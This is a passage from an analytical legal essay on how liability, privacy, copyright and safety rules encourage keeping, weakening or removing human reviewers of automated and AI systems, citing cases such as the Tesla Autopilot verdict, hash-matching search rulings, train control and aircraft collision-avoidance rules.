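Careful review is much cheaper overall, but the developer saves $8 per decision by choosing the click. If it had to pay for all the harm, its costs would match the total column and it would choose careful review. The shift in liability is unfair to the reviewer, and it also removes most of the developer's reason to pay for a reviewer who can find mistakes.

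Courts could correct this by making the shift in liability depend on what the reviewer could realistically have done. If the doctor who only clicks absorbed no liability, the developer would pay $502 for the click and $110 for careful review. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument. They distinguish a person who can only stop a system from one who makes the final choice or works with it throughout, and want the law to assign responsibility to match, without "scapegoating" people for failures outside their control. Tschider goes further and proposes a statute that would move liability from the human in the loop to the people who design, test and manage the system.

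Both proposals have drawbacks. A court would need evidence held by the developer and the hospital about workload, training and what the screen showed. A reviewer who can never be liable also has less reason to pay attention. A rule that excused Vasquez completely because of Uber's bad design would also have excused later backup drivers who watched television on duty.

### When overriding the software becomes negligent

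A doctor is negligent if their treatment falls below the standard of care. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that this rule could eventually make doctors follow software. Once a diagnostic system clearly outperforms doctors, a reasonable doctor would use it, so not using it becomes negligent. A doctor who uses it but rejects its diagnosis also takes a legal risk, because if the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can show that the more accurate system's diagnosis was right.

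Suppose a doctor disagrees with the software's recommended treatment in 100 cases and is right in 60. If the doctor always follows the software, 60 patients get the wrong treatment, but the doctor has a defence because following it met the standard of care. If the doctor always overrides it, only 40 patients get the wrong treatment, but all 40 have a strong claim against the doctor. A doctor who worried mainly about lawsuits would follow the software, and 20 more patients would get the wrong treatment.

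Crootof and colleagues stress that, under this argument, doctors would stay in the loop but defer more, and their skills would decline with disuse. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau also worried that if most medical records eventually contained machine diagnoses, developers would train new systems on those records and doctors would find it harder to audit the results. They proposed changing malpractice law so that the standard of care requires doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

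Protecting overrides, as the proposal does, will injure patients if the software is better than doctors and they mostly override it wrongly. The case for the proposal is strongest where doctors can tell which of the system's answers are wrong, as in the example above, or where their independent judgement is needed to detect a decline in the system's performance. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues thought the predicted outcome was not close, because using AI was then far from the standard of care.

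### Experiments with mock jurors

American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, so researchers have tested how potential jurors react to doctors who reject AI advice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses, excluding the rest mainly for failed comprehension checks. Each person read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

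In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not on juries. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision and so a lower risk of liability.

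| AI's advice | Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the participants thought a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was less reasonable than one who followed its advice and gave five times as much. In the later samples, the difference between these two doctors was small and not statistically significant, so rejecting unusual advice no longer seemed to count against a doctor. It did not protect them either, although some legal scholars had predicted that doctors would be safest if they kept to standard treatment whatever the software advised.

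When the AI recommended the standard dose, every group rated a doctor who accepted the advice more highly than one who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law gives doctors a strong incentive to accept standard advice. The pattern has lasted, but the American gap shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The doctor who rejected standard advice departed from both ordinary practice and the software's recommendation, and the experiments had no version without AI, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

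Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, said that this could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing the abnormality without AI. The team also found that participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI, and that telling participants how often the AI made errors reduced the blame.

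Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 test of whether the order of work affects perceived liability. The researchers told 282 mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two.

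The second reading did not help the patient in the story, so the participants were rewarding the process and not the result. That reward may still be useful, because a radiologist who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer is less exposed to automation bias, and a hospital now has a legal reason to pay for the extra time. But more than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who read twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

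These results suggest that doctors may face pressure to agree with software even before it outperforms them. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the 2026 study, said of the radiologist's position, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The safe response is to order another scan whenever the AI raises an alarm, which costs money and worries healthy patients.

The experiments are a rough guide to real trials. Participants read a short scenario online, without hearing the expert witnesses that each side would call, and rated or judged conduct without awarding damages. The German doctors came from four academic hospitals and may know less about lawsuits than the experts whom courts appoint. The questions covered only the doctor, not how to divide blame between the doctor and the software's maker. The experiments therefore support the argument that liability pushes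 doctors to defer, but do not test Elish's claim that the nearest human takes blame that belongs to others.

### The United Kingdom: immunity for the person in the driving seat

Once its scheme is in force, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect the "user-in-charge", the person in the driving seat, from criminal liability for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the authorities will deal with the company responsible for the feature, which could face a fine or lose its authorisation. The user will remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

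Under a separate 2018 law, someone injured by a self-driving car can claim compensation from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was careless, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A company can therefore no longer shift most of the cost away from itself by putting a person in the seat.

The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out, so the user's protection depends on the length of that warning. Ten seconds may be enough for someone who is watching the road but not for someone who has spent an hour reading. The immunity covers only users of vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It would not have helped Vasquez, who was testing a prototype, and it does not help a driver who uses a system that only assists with steering and speed. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead drivers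 into thinking such a system can drive the car by itself.

### American verdicts on driver assistance

In the United States, drivers who use assistance systems have usually taken the blame for crashes. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter, in what NHPR says is believed to be the first felony case of its kind. In 2023, Tesla won two civil trials in California over crashes that the injured people or their families blamed on Autopilot.

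A federal jury in Miami reached a different result in August 2025. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and had already settled with the victims. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

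The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. This split resembles the invented example, since the human bore two-thirds of the cost. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total, about $243 million, was nearly twice the full compensation. Tesla said it would appeal.

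One verdict doesn't change the law, and other juries may again put all the blame on the driver. But a company that expects punitive damages cannot treat an inattentive driver as inexpensive protection against liability. The verdict also gives the company a reason to check whether drivers are watching the road, because its knowledge of their inattention can become evidence against it.

### The European Union: product liability without the missing directive

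The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage that its defective product causes, even without proof of negligence. The directive expressly covers software, including AI, whereas lawyers had disputed whether the 1985 version did. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that its product was defective if it refuses.

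The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a third party's mistake to reduce what it owes the injured person. If defective software recommends a lethal dose and a doctor carelessly approves it, the patient's family can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. In the invented example, the 80% shift would not apply to the family's claim, though the manufacturer might recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The 1985 directive had the same rule on third parties, but the new one clearly applies it to software.

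A manufacturer may still argue that its product was safe because it was meant for use under a doctor's supervision. The directive requires courts to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so a claimant could reply that busy doctors predictably approve recommendations without checking them. Courts have not yet decided how far to accept that reply.

Fault by the injured person can still reduce the payment, so companies have an incentive to make the customer the human in the loop, as a car company does when it requires drivers to supervise the system driving the car. Tschider makes the same complaint about American consumer products, whose buyers must supervise AI they can't understand. The directive does stop manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

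The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a lost job or a refused loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

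The proposal also gave companies an incentive to add a nominal human. It excluded cases in which software only advised a person who then made the decision, on the reasoning that a claimant could trace the harm to that person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this exclusion rewarded companies for claiming that a system had a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. The proposal would therefore probably have done little for an applicant rejected by a recruiter who had merely approved a low score. It would have done more for applicants rejected by software alone, who must now rely mainly on data protection law, discrimination law and national liability rules.

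## How legal silence, duties to perform, and privacy and copyright rules remove people

The liability rules in the previous section usually leave a person in the process, even when fear of a malpractice claim makes a doctor defer to the software. Other parts of the law lead organisations to remove the person entirely. In some fields the law doesn't require human involvement, so organisations decide based on cost and speed. In others, human review creates a legal burden that an automated scan may avoid.

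### Trading and content moderation

Trading firms pay to put their computers near a stock exchange because a shorter cable gets their orders in slightly earlier. No American rule requires a person to approve each order. Crootof and colleagues point out that the lack of such a rule is a policy choice, since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could require a human signature on every trade.

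Regulators have settled for limits and monitoring. Since 2010 the SEC has required brokers to run automatic checks that block orders above preset limits. EU rules also require firms to watch their algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Under Baum and Laux's test, the person watching counts as a switch, though an algorithm can send thousands of orders in those five seconds. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades, as they did with more than 20,000 after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

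In content moderation, the main pressure to automate is volume. In early 2020, users uploaded more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching one day's uploads once would have taken 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act adds to the pressure by generally shielding platforms from liability for removing lawful posts. A platform can therefore save money by automating and usually owes nothing to a user whose post its software wrongly removes.

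YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020. Automated systems had flagged about 5.7 million of them, though an employee may still have looked at a flagged video before YouTube removed it. TikTok reported that software removed about 184 million (87%) of the roughly 211 million videos it took down in the first three months of 2025. It later restored about 7.5 million videos, but it probably made more mistakes than that, since many users never complain.

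The EU's Digital Services Act also lets software take the first decision, but staff must be involved if the user objects. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain about a removed post or a suspended account. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. It must also tell users when it used automation in the original decision, which avoids the problem Crick raised of people never learning that AI affected them.

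The EU's Digital Services Act requires staff supervision only for decisions on complaints, which keeps the human work manageable. If users complained about 2% of TikTok's 184 million automated removals, staff would have to deal with about 3.7 million cases. The word "supervision" is a weakness because it could mean that a qualified employee reads each complaint, or that one oversees software that drafts thousands of replies. The ban on deciding complaints "solely" by automated means leaves the same room for rubber-stamping as Article 22 of the GDPR, and the Act sets no minimum time per complaint. Users who lose can go to a certified outside dispute body, but its decision does not bind the platform. Most small companies are exempt from the complaint rule.

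### Duties to shareholders and clients

Where the law leaves the choice open, a company may argue that its other duties oblige it to automate. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, expects directors to try in good faith to maximise the company's value for its shareholders. Stockbrokers owe their customers "best execution", which means seeking the most favourable terms reasonably available for an order. A broker who held every order for human approval while the price moved would have trouble defending the delay.

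The directors' duty has much less legal force. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that informed directors made in good faith, and in Delaware directors are liable for carelessness only if it is extreme. This deference protects a board whether it replaces its human reviewers or keeps them for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. A shareholder who sued because the company still paid supervisors to read dismissal files would almost certainly lose.

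The duty can even favour human monitoring. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that automated safety decisions and had nobody report the results to it might face a similar claim.

Crootof and colleagues think fiduciary duties matter mostly because they reinforce a business culture that puts performance above dignity or fairness, and because managers can cite them to defend unpopular decisions. This defense does not always work. The public condemned Martin Shkreli, a drug company executive, even though he cited his shareholders to defend a steep price rise on a lifesaving medicine. Crootof and colleagues suspect that companies would get more sympathy for cutting people out of algorithmic decisions.

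### When a scan is not a search

Some lawyers defend the National Security Agency's reported theory that machine processing is not a "search". The federal judge Richard Posner wrote in 2005 that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". On this view, a program could sort a million emails without searching any of them, and a search would begin only when an officer read one. The legal scholar Bruce Boyden has made a similar argument about the Wiretap Act, the federal law against intercepting communications. He says the Act has always required at least the prospect of human review.

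The argument that software does not invade privacy when no person reads the messages has some appeal, because a program does not gossip or form opinions of people. But its output can lead to an investigation or a refusal, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argues that automated decisions can themselves harm privacy. Courts have also not always accepted that scanning by software falls outside the law on interception. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed over Google's use of software to scan Gmail messages for advertising.

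An organisation that relies on the theory has a reason to let software read everything and to involve employees only when the software finds something. No stranger then reads most people's messages. However, nobody checks the messages that the software passed over or misread, so its errors are harder to notice.

### Files that no employee has opened

American courts have considered whether a machine's inspection counts as a human's mainly in cases about child sexual abuse material. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) describes how Google finds this material. A trained reviewer opens an image and labels it as apparently illegal, and software converts the image into a "hash", a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Google compares stored hashes with those of files that other users upload. When two match, federal law requires Google to report the new file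 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A reviewer sometimes, but not always, opens the new file before Google reports it.

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not bind private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, and federal agents then examined it without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was not a new search because the agents were virtually certain to learn nothing significant beyond what the employees had found. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a hash match can substitute for a person's inspection.

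The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that an officer needed a warrant to view the defendant's email attachments, which nobody at Google had opened. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), as did the Fourth Circuit in *Lowers*. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) had held that no warrant was necessary, and the Eleventh Circuit sided with them in *United States v. Brillhart* in July 2026.

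The dispute is partly about accuracy. The courts that require no warrant treat a match as near-certain proof that the two files are the same. The legal blog post *CA11* quotes the Eleventh Circuit's view that Google "simply used a computer" so that one person would not have to confirm what another had already decided. In *Lowers*, by contrast, the record contained no evidence of how often Google's system matched files that were not identical.

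The other part is about whose privacy is at stake, and better evidence that the software is accurate would not settle it. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits compare an unopened file to a sealed container. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so in their view a reviewer who opened another user's copy of a file did not open this user's copy. This is the stronger argument for a warrant because it holds even if the software makes no mistakes. Its drawback is that police must get a warrant to open a file even when they are almost certain what it contains.

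Some matching software is looser than that in *Brillhart*, where any alteration to a photograph would have changed its hash. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's video tool also flags modified versions of known videos and videos that contain only part of one. The court knew of no ruling that an inexact match was enough, and left the question open. The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning would also be hard to apply to AI that judges new images by itself, because no person would have examined those images before. That court stressed that Google's process did not entirely replace human review, since a person had examined the original image.

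The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the broadest view in January 2026, in a case about a video that Snapchat's software had flagged. It rejected the defendant's argument that a human must have made the first search, according to Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?* The evidence that the software was reliable was thin, since the only witness at the suppression hearing was a sheriff's detective who said so from his own experience, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. The defendant asked the U.S. Supreme Court for review in April, and the Court listed the petition for its conference on 28 September, according to the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

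### Why a company might have someone look first

The private-search doctrine can also favour human review. If a Google employee opens a file and sees illegal material, an officer can generally view the same file without a warrant, even in the circuits that reject hash matches. In *Lowers*, Google's reviewers had opened 31 of the defendant's 156 uploaded files, and an employee at the national centre opened only the same 31. On the court's reasoning, there was no violation until a detective opened at least three of the other 125.

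Human review by the company mainly benefits the police, while the company pays the reviewers and exposes them to distressing images. Even so, Yahoo's policy was to have a person check every file before reporting it, according to the Eleventh Circuit. Google checked three of the four files it reported in that case. When no company moderator has checked a file, a warrant rule also brings in a judge, who need not see the image but has to decide whether there is enough evidence to open the file.

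Police have often kept their evidence even when they should have had a warrant, which weakens the incentive. The Second Circuit applied an exception for officers who act in good faith, and the Fourth found the link between the illegal viewing and the later evidence too remote. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), the government did not dispute that an agent's viewing was unlawful, but the Seventh Circuit upheld the later warrant because the rest of the agent's affidavit was sufficient. The Ninth Circuit, however, overturned Wilson's conviction. Officers in the circuits that now clearly require a warrant will also find it harder to claim good faith.

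A separate argument could make the hash dispute irrelevant. In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that a user had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by agreeing to a provider's terms of service. If that is right, police can search such files without a warrant even if no person has looked at them first. The Fourth Circuit had rejected a similar argument in *Lowers*. In June the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a company (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). In *Blocker v. United States*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) have asked the Court to decide whether terms of service still permit warrantless searches after *Chatrie*.

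### Copyright takedowns

Copyright law may discourage human review because a person who looks at a video may have to consider fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, for example for criticism or parody. Fair use depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the user took and the effect on the market. Judging these factors takes time and sometimes a lawyer, whereas software can detect a song in seconds.

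Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a platform a notice asking it to remove a video. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the law does not authorise the use. In 2007 Universal Music sent YouTube a notice about a 29-second home video in which Stephanie Lenz's toddler danced to a Prince song. A Universal employee had watched the video, but his instructions did not tell him to consider fair use, so his involvement did not help Lenz on that question.

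In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. The duty is easy to satisfy because an honest belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if it is unreasonable. Software has no belief for a court to examine, but an employee who looked at an obvious parody and reported it anyway could give the uploader evidence of bad faith.

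Copyright owners who send automated notices may still have breached the duty if nobody considered fair use. The court's first opinion suggested that algorithms might be acceptable for handling large volumes, but the court deleted that passage in 2016 and left the question open.

The duty in *Lenz* does not directly apply to YouTube's Content ID, because Content ID claims operate under YouTube's own rules and are not notices under the Act. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and the software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it applies the owner's standing instruction to block the video, track it or take its advertising revenue. Crootof and colleagues, citing a report by the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, say that YouTube purportedly automates this work partly because involving a person would raise expectations of a fair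 use analysis. The volume of claims is probably reason enough to automate, since YouTube reported more than 700 million in the first half of 2021.

Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of those claims, but won about 60% of the disputes. Neither figure shows how many claims were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to object, and some uploaders will not risk a conflict with a record company over a short clip. The first person to consider a dispute normally works for the claimant, who has an interest in rejecting it. If the claimant then sends a formal takedown notice, the Act and the duty in *Lenz* apply.

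The EU's 2019 copyright directive puts a human into the process earlier. Article 17 requires human review when users of a large sharing platform complain that it wrongly blocked or removed their upload. This is a firmer requirement than the supervision required by the Digital Services Act, but the upload may stay offline while the user waits, which matters most for commentary on current events.

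## Rules that bar a human decision or a human override

When software blocks an upload, users can usually object, and the complaint may reach a person. A legislature could go further and forbid any person to make or change the decision. As of March 2023, Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban. The strongest candidate since then is an October 2023 California law on counting votes.

Several older rules are similar but weaker. Some require a machine to act when the person fails to. Others require the person to follow the machine's instruction. Still others set the result by formula, so the person only supplies the facts.

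| Rule | What it does | What a person may still do |
|---|---|---|
| US train control | Brakes the train if the crew does not | Drive within the limits |
| US emergency braking standard for cars | Brakes the car if the driver does not, and bans most off switches | Brake earlier or steer away |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Orders pilots to follow the system | Refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft |
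| Federal sentencing guidelines, 1987–2005 | Fixed a range by formula | Find the facts, choose within the range, depart in unusual cases |
| Workers' compensation schedules | Fix the payment by formula | Judge the injury's cause and severity |
| California vote counting | Forbids most counting by hand | Check a sample |

### Counting ballots in California

In 2023 the supervisors of Shasta County, a northern California county with more than 110,000 registered voters, stopped using their voting machines and chose to count ballots by hand. Jefferson Public Radio (2023) reported that hand counting had proved slower, more expensive and less accurate than state-approved machines.

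The state responded within months. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 969* (2023) bars officials from counting ballots by hand in a regularly scheduled election with more than 1,000 registered voters, or in any other election with more than 5,000. Officials must use a certified system to "tabulate votes". To count by hand in a smaller election, they need a state-approved plan. They may also count by hand in a disaster or other emergency if they cannot use the machines.

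California's ban on hand-counting votes is a true prohibition, because people are able and willing to do the job and the law requires a machine to do it instead. A vote tabulator is an algorithm in Crootof and colleagues' broad sense, a set of instructions that a machine executes. The ban covers only the first count, which begins when the polls close, and California separately requires a hand tally of a 1% sample to check the machines. Because people still check the results, the ban is easier to defend than one that stops them from correcting the machine.

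In June 2026, 56% of voters in Shasta County, California, approved a measure that would have required hand counting and photo identification and ended most voting by mail. On 9 November a judge permanently blocked it as "wholly contrary to existing state law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shasta County measure that sought to eliminate most mail-in voting* (2026). The measure's supporters, whose lawyer said the ruling left voters no say over how their own elections are run, may appeal. The vote is weak evidence that people wanted hand counting in particular. The incoming county clerk suggested that the heavily promoted identification rule may have carried the measure, Jefferson Public Radio's *Sweeping Shasta County election changes temporarily blocked in court* (2026) reports.

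### Brakes that act when the person does not

American railways must run "positive train control" on many main lines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Positive Train Control systems* (2020) requires the system to "reliably and functionally prevent" collisions between trains. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC System Information*, it must also prevent derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through a wrongly set switch. It can stop a train before a red signal if the engineer fails to. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (2022), it forces a full stop in many cases and a low speed in others. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) reports that it covered 57,536 route-miles in 2020.

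An engineer who obeys the signals keeps control of the train throughout. The rule only removes the choice to continue past a limit. In Baum and Laux's terms, the rule reverses the usual roles, since the person runs the process and the machine is the switch that can intervene.

The braking standard for cars has the same structure, but it also restricts the off switch. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires new cars to brake automatically when they are about to hit a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. It forbids manufacturers to supply a control that disables the system, with exceptions that include police vehicles and towing. Even after a permitted shutdown, the system must normally come back on at the next start. The ban applies to the manufacturer, and the driver can still brake earlier or steer away. The requirements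 do not specify whether a driver may cancel a single braking event by pressing the accelerator. In most of the tests, the driver releases the accelerator when the warning sounds.

The European Union also requires emergency braking on buses and trucks, but their drivers must be able to override it and to switch it off through a deliberate sequence of actions.

The American standard for automatic emergency braking does not apply yet. The traffic safety agency estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, but carmakers challenged it in court. The agency has proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*).

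In June 2026 the same agency proposed to let manufacturers leave the brake pedal out of driverless cars. One reason, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, is that a passenger could press the pedal by accident and interfere with the software. The proposal would permit cars without a human override but not require them.

### Pilots who must obey

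On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The system told the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend.

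The investigators found that the international rules on responding to the system were ambiguous, so regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently (FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). They recommended that pilots be required to obey the system whatever the controller said. A bulletin from EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, quotes an international rule that requires this.

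The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of the European version, requires pilots to follow a collision-avoidance instruction immediately, even if the controller says otherwise, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may refuse only if obeying would jeopardise the aircraft's safety. The European regulator, EASA, has warned crews not to read their manuals as permission to disregard an instruction because of what they can see from the cockpit. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.3201 General* still leaves the pilot in command responsible for avoiding a collision.

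The pilot is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the manoeuvre normally happens only when the pilot flies it, but the law leaves the pilot almost no choice about flying it. The law restricts the controller more, forbidding any attempt to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. That is a true prohibition on a human override, though it usually lasts less than a minute.

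The reason for strict obedience does not extend far beyond aviation. The collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who departs from them, even for sensible reasons, can fly into the path the other aircraft has been told to take. There is no such coordination with a second system when a doctor rejects an algorithm's diagnosis or a supervisor refuses to dismiss a worker.

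### Results fixed by formula

The federal sentencing guidelines, in force from 1987, worked like a program that a judge ran by hand. The judge gave the crime a level from 1 to 43 and put the defendant's record in one of six categories, and a table gave a range of months in prison. Level 20 with little or no record meant 33 to 41 months. By statute, the judge had to stay within the range unless the case had a feature that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered.

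Judges therefore kept a limited power to override the guidelines. They also decided facts that changed the sentencing range, such as the weight of the drugs, and this practice led to the end of the mandatory system. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a jury to decide such facts if they raise a binding maximum sentence. The Court responded by making the guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion, although their lack of discretion had not been the constitutional problem.

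Workers' compensation schedules are stricter about the result. Under the American scheme for federal employees, an employee who loses a hand gets 244 weeks of compensation, whether they are a surgeon at a veterans' hospital or a lawyer. Nobody may override the schedule to give the surgeon more weeks, but the claim can still involve human judgement. For a partial loss, the number of weeks falls in proportion, so a doctor who rates the loss at 20% instead of 30% reduces the award by about 24 weeks.

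Crootof and colleagues think it would be a short step from such rules to requiring judges to use algorithms for sentences or damages, though they would not endorse that step. But legislators and commissions publish these tables, so a defendant could check the arithmetic of a guidelines sentence, whereas Eric Loomis could not check his risk score in Wisconsin.

### Lobel's case for taking people out

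In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that law should sometimes require automation. She proposes a right to demand AI, a duty to use it where it outperforms people and, in some circumstances, a ban on human intervention. The condition is evidence that the machine is the safest or most consistent way to reach an agreed goal. Lobel wants lawmakers to compare machines with people on their results, the number of people each can serve, how explainable their reasoning is, how traceable their failures are, their prospects of improvement, and the liability rules that apply to them.

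Lobel argues that lawmakers judge AI against perfection without examining the human alternative. She blames this partly on a preference for whatever is already in place and on people's inflated view of their own judgement. In transport, she cites a California bill that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel approves of the 2023 veto and argues that a driver's override could make the trucks less safe.

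Lobel exaggerates when she says that no laws mandate automation. Train control was already compulsory, and California had told its counties to count votes by machine a year earlier. Her main precedent is also weaker than she suggests. It is a rule that lets aircraft fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically at high altitude if they use an accurate autopilot. Lobel says this puts humans out of the loop, but the pilots monitor the autopilot and take over if it fails, so they are on the loop.

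Most of her other examples also need no ban. She wants the state to clear old criminal records automatically and agencies to make their documents searchable. A duty to automate would achieve both, and forbidding a clerk to clear a record the software had missed would help nobody.

Evidence that software outperforms a person does not by itself justify forbidding the person to correct it. Suppose software gets 2 cases in 100 wrong and an official working alone gets 10 wrong. Lobel's comparison favours the software. If an official reviewing its output corrects one of the two errors and adds none, one error remains, and a ban on corrections would double the number. If the official also changes three correct results to wrong ones, there are four errors, and a ban would halve them. A legislature would have to compare the software alone with the software under review, and the six points do not include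 this comparison. One of Lobel's examples, a study by Amit Haim, found that software improved the work of child welfare caseworkers, which supports keeping the caseworker.

### Unforeseen cases, repeated errors and being heard

Software fails in situations unlike those it was built for. Crootof and colleagues point out that a human driver who had never seen a kangaroo would still steer around one at night. Truck drivers have reported emergency brakes that reacted to the shadow of an overpass, and American regulators are investigating 18 complaints about one make of truck, some involving trucks that stopped in a traffic lane (Land Line's *NHTSA*). Rule-makers seem to have expected such cases, since the collision-avoidance rule has an exception for danger, the vote-counting law has one for emergencies, and the braking standard has one for towing.

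Lobel does not respond to critics by name, but her essay offers a reply by arguing that people fail too, and that the drawbacks of keeping them count as much as the drawbacks of replacing them. That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not rule out a narrow exception like the pilot's, which keeps most of the benefit of obedience.

Automation also repeats its mistakes. A careless official harms the people whose cases he or she handles, but a faulty rule harms everyone it applies to, as Australia's averaging of incomes did in the Robodebt scheme. Lobel would answer with two of her six points, that a recurring fault is easier to trace than scattered human errors and that one correction can fix every later case. But somebody must first find the fault, and overrides are one way to do so, because a cluster of them suggests that something is wrong. A ban on overrides would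 remove that signal unless the law also required a check like California's sample of ballots.

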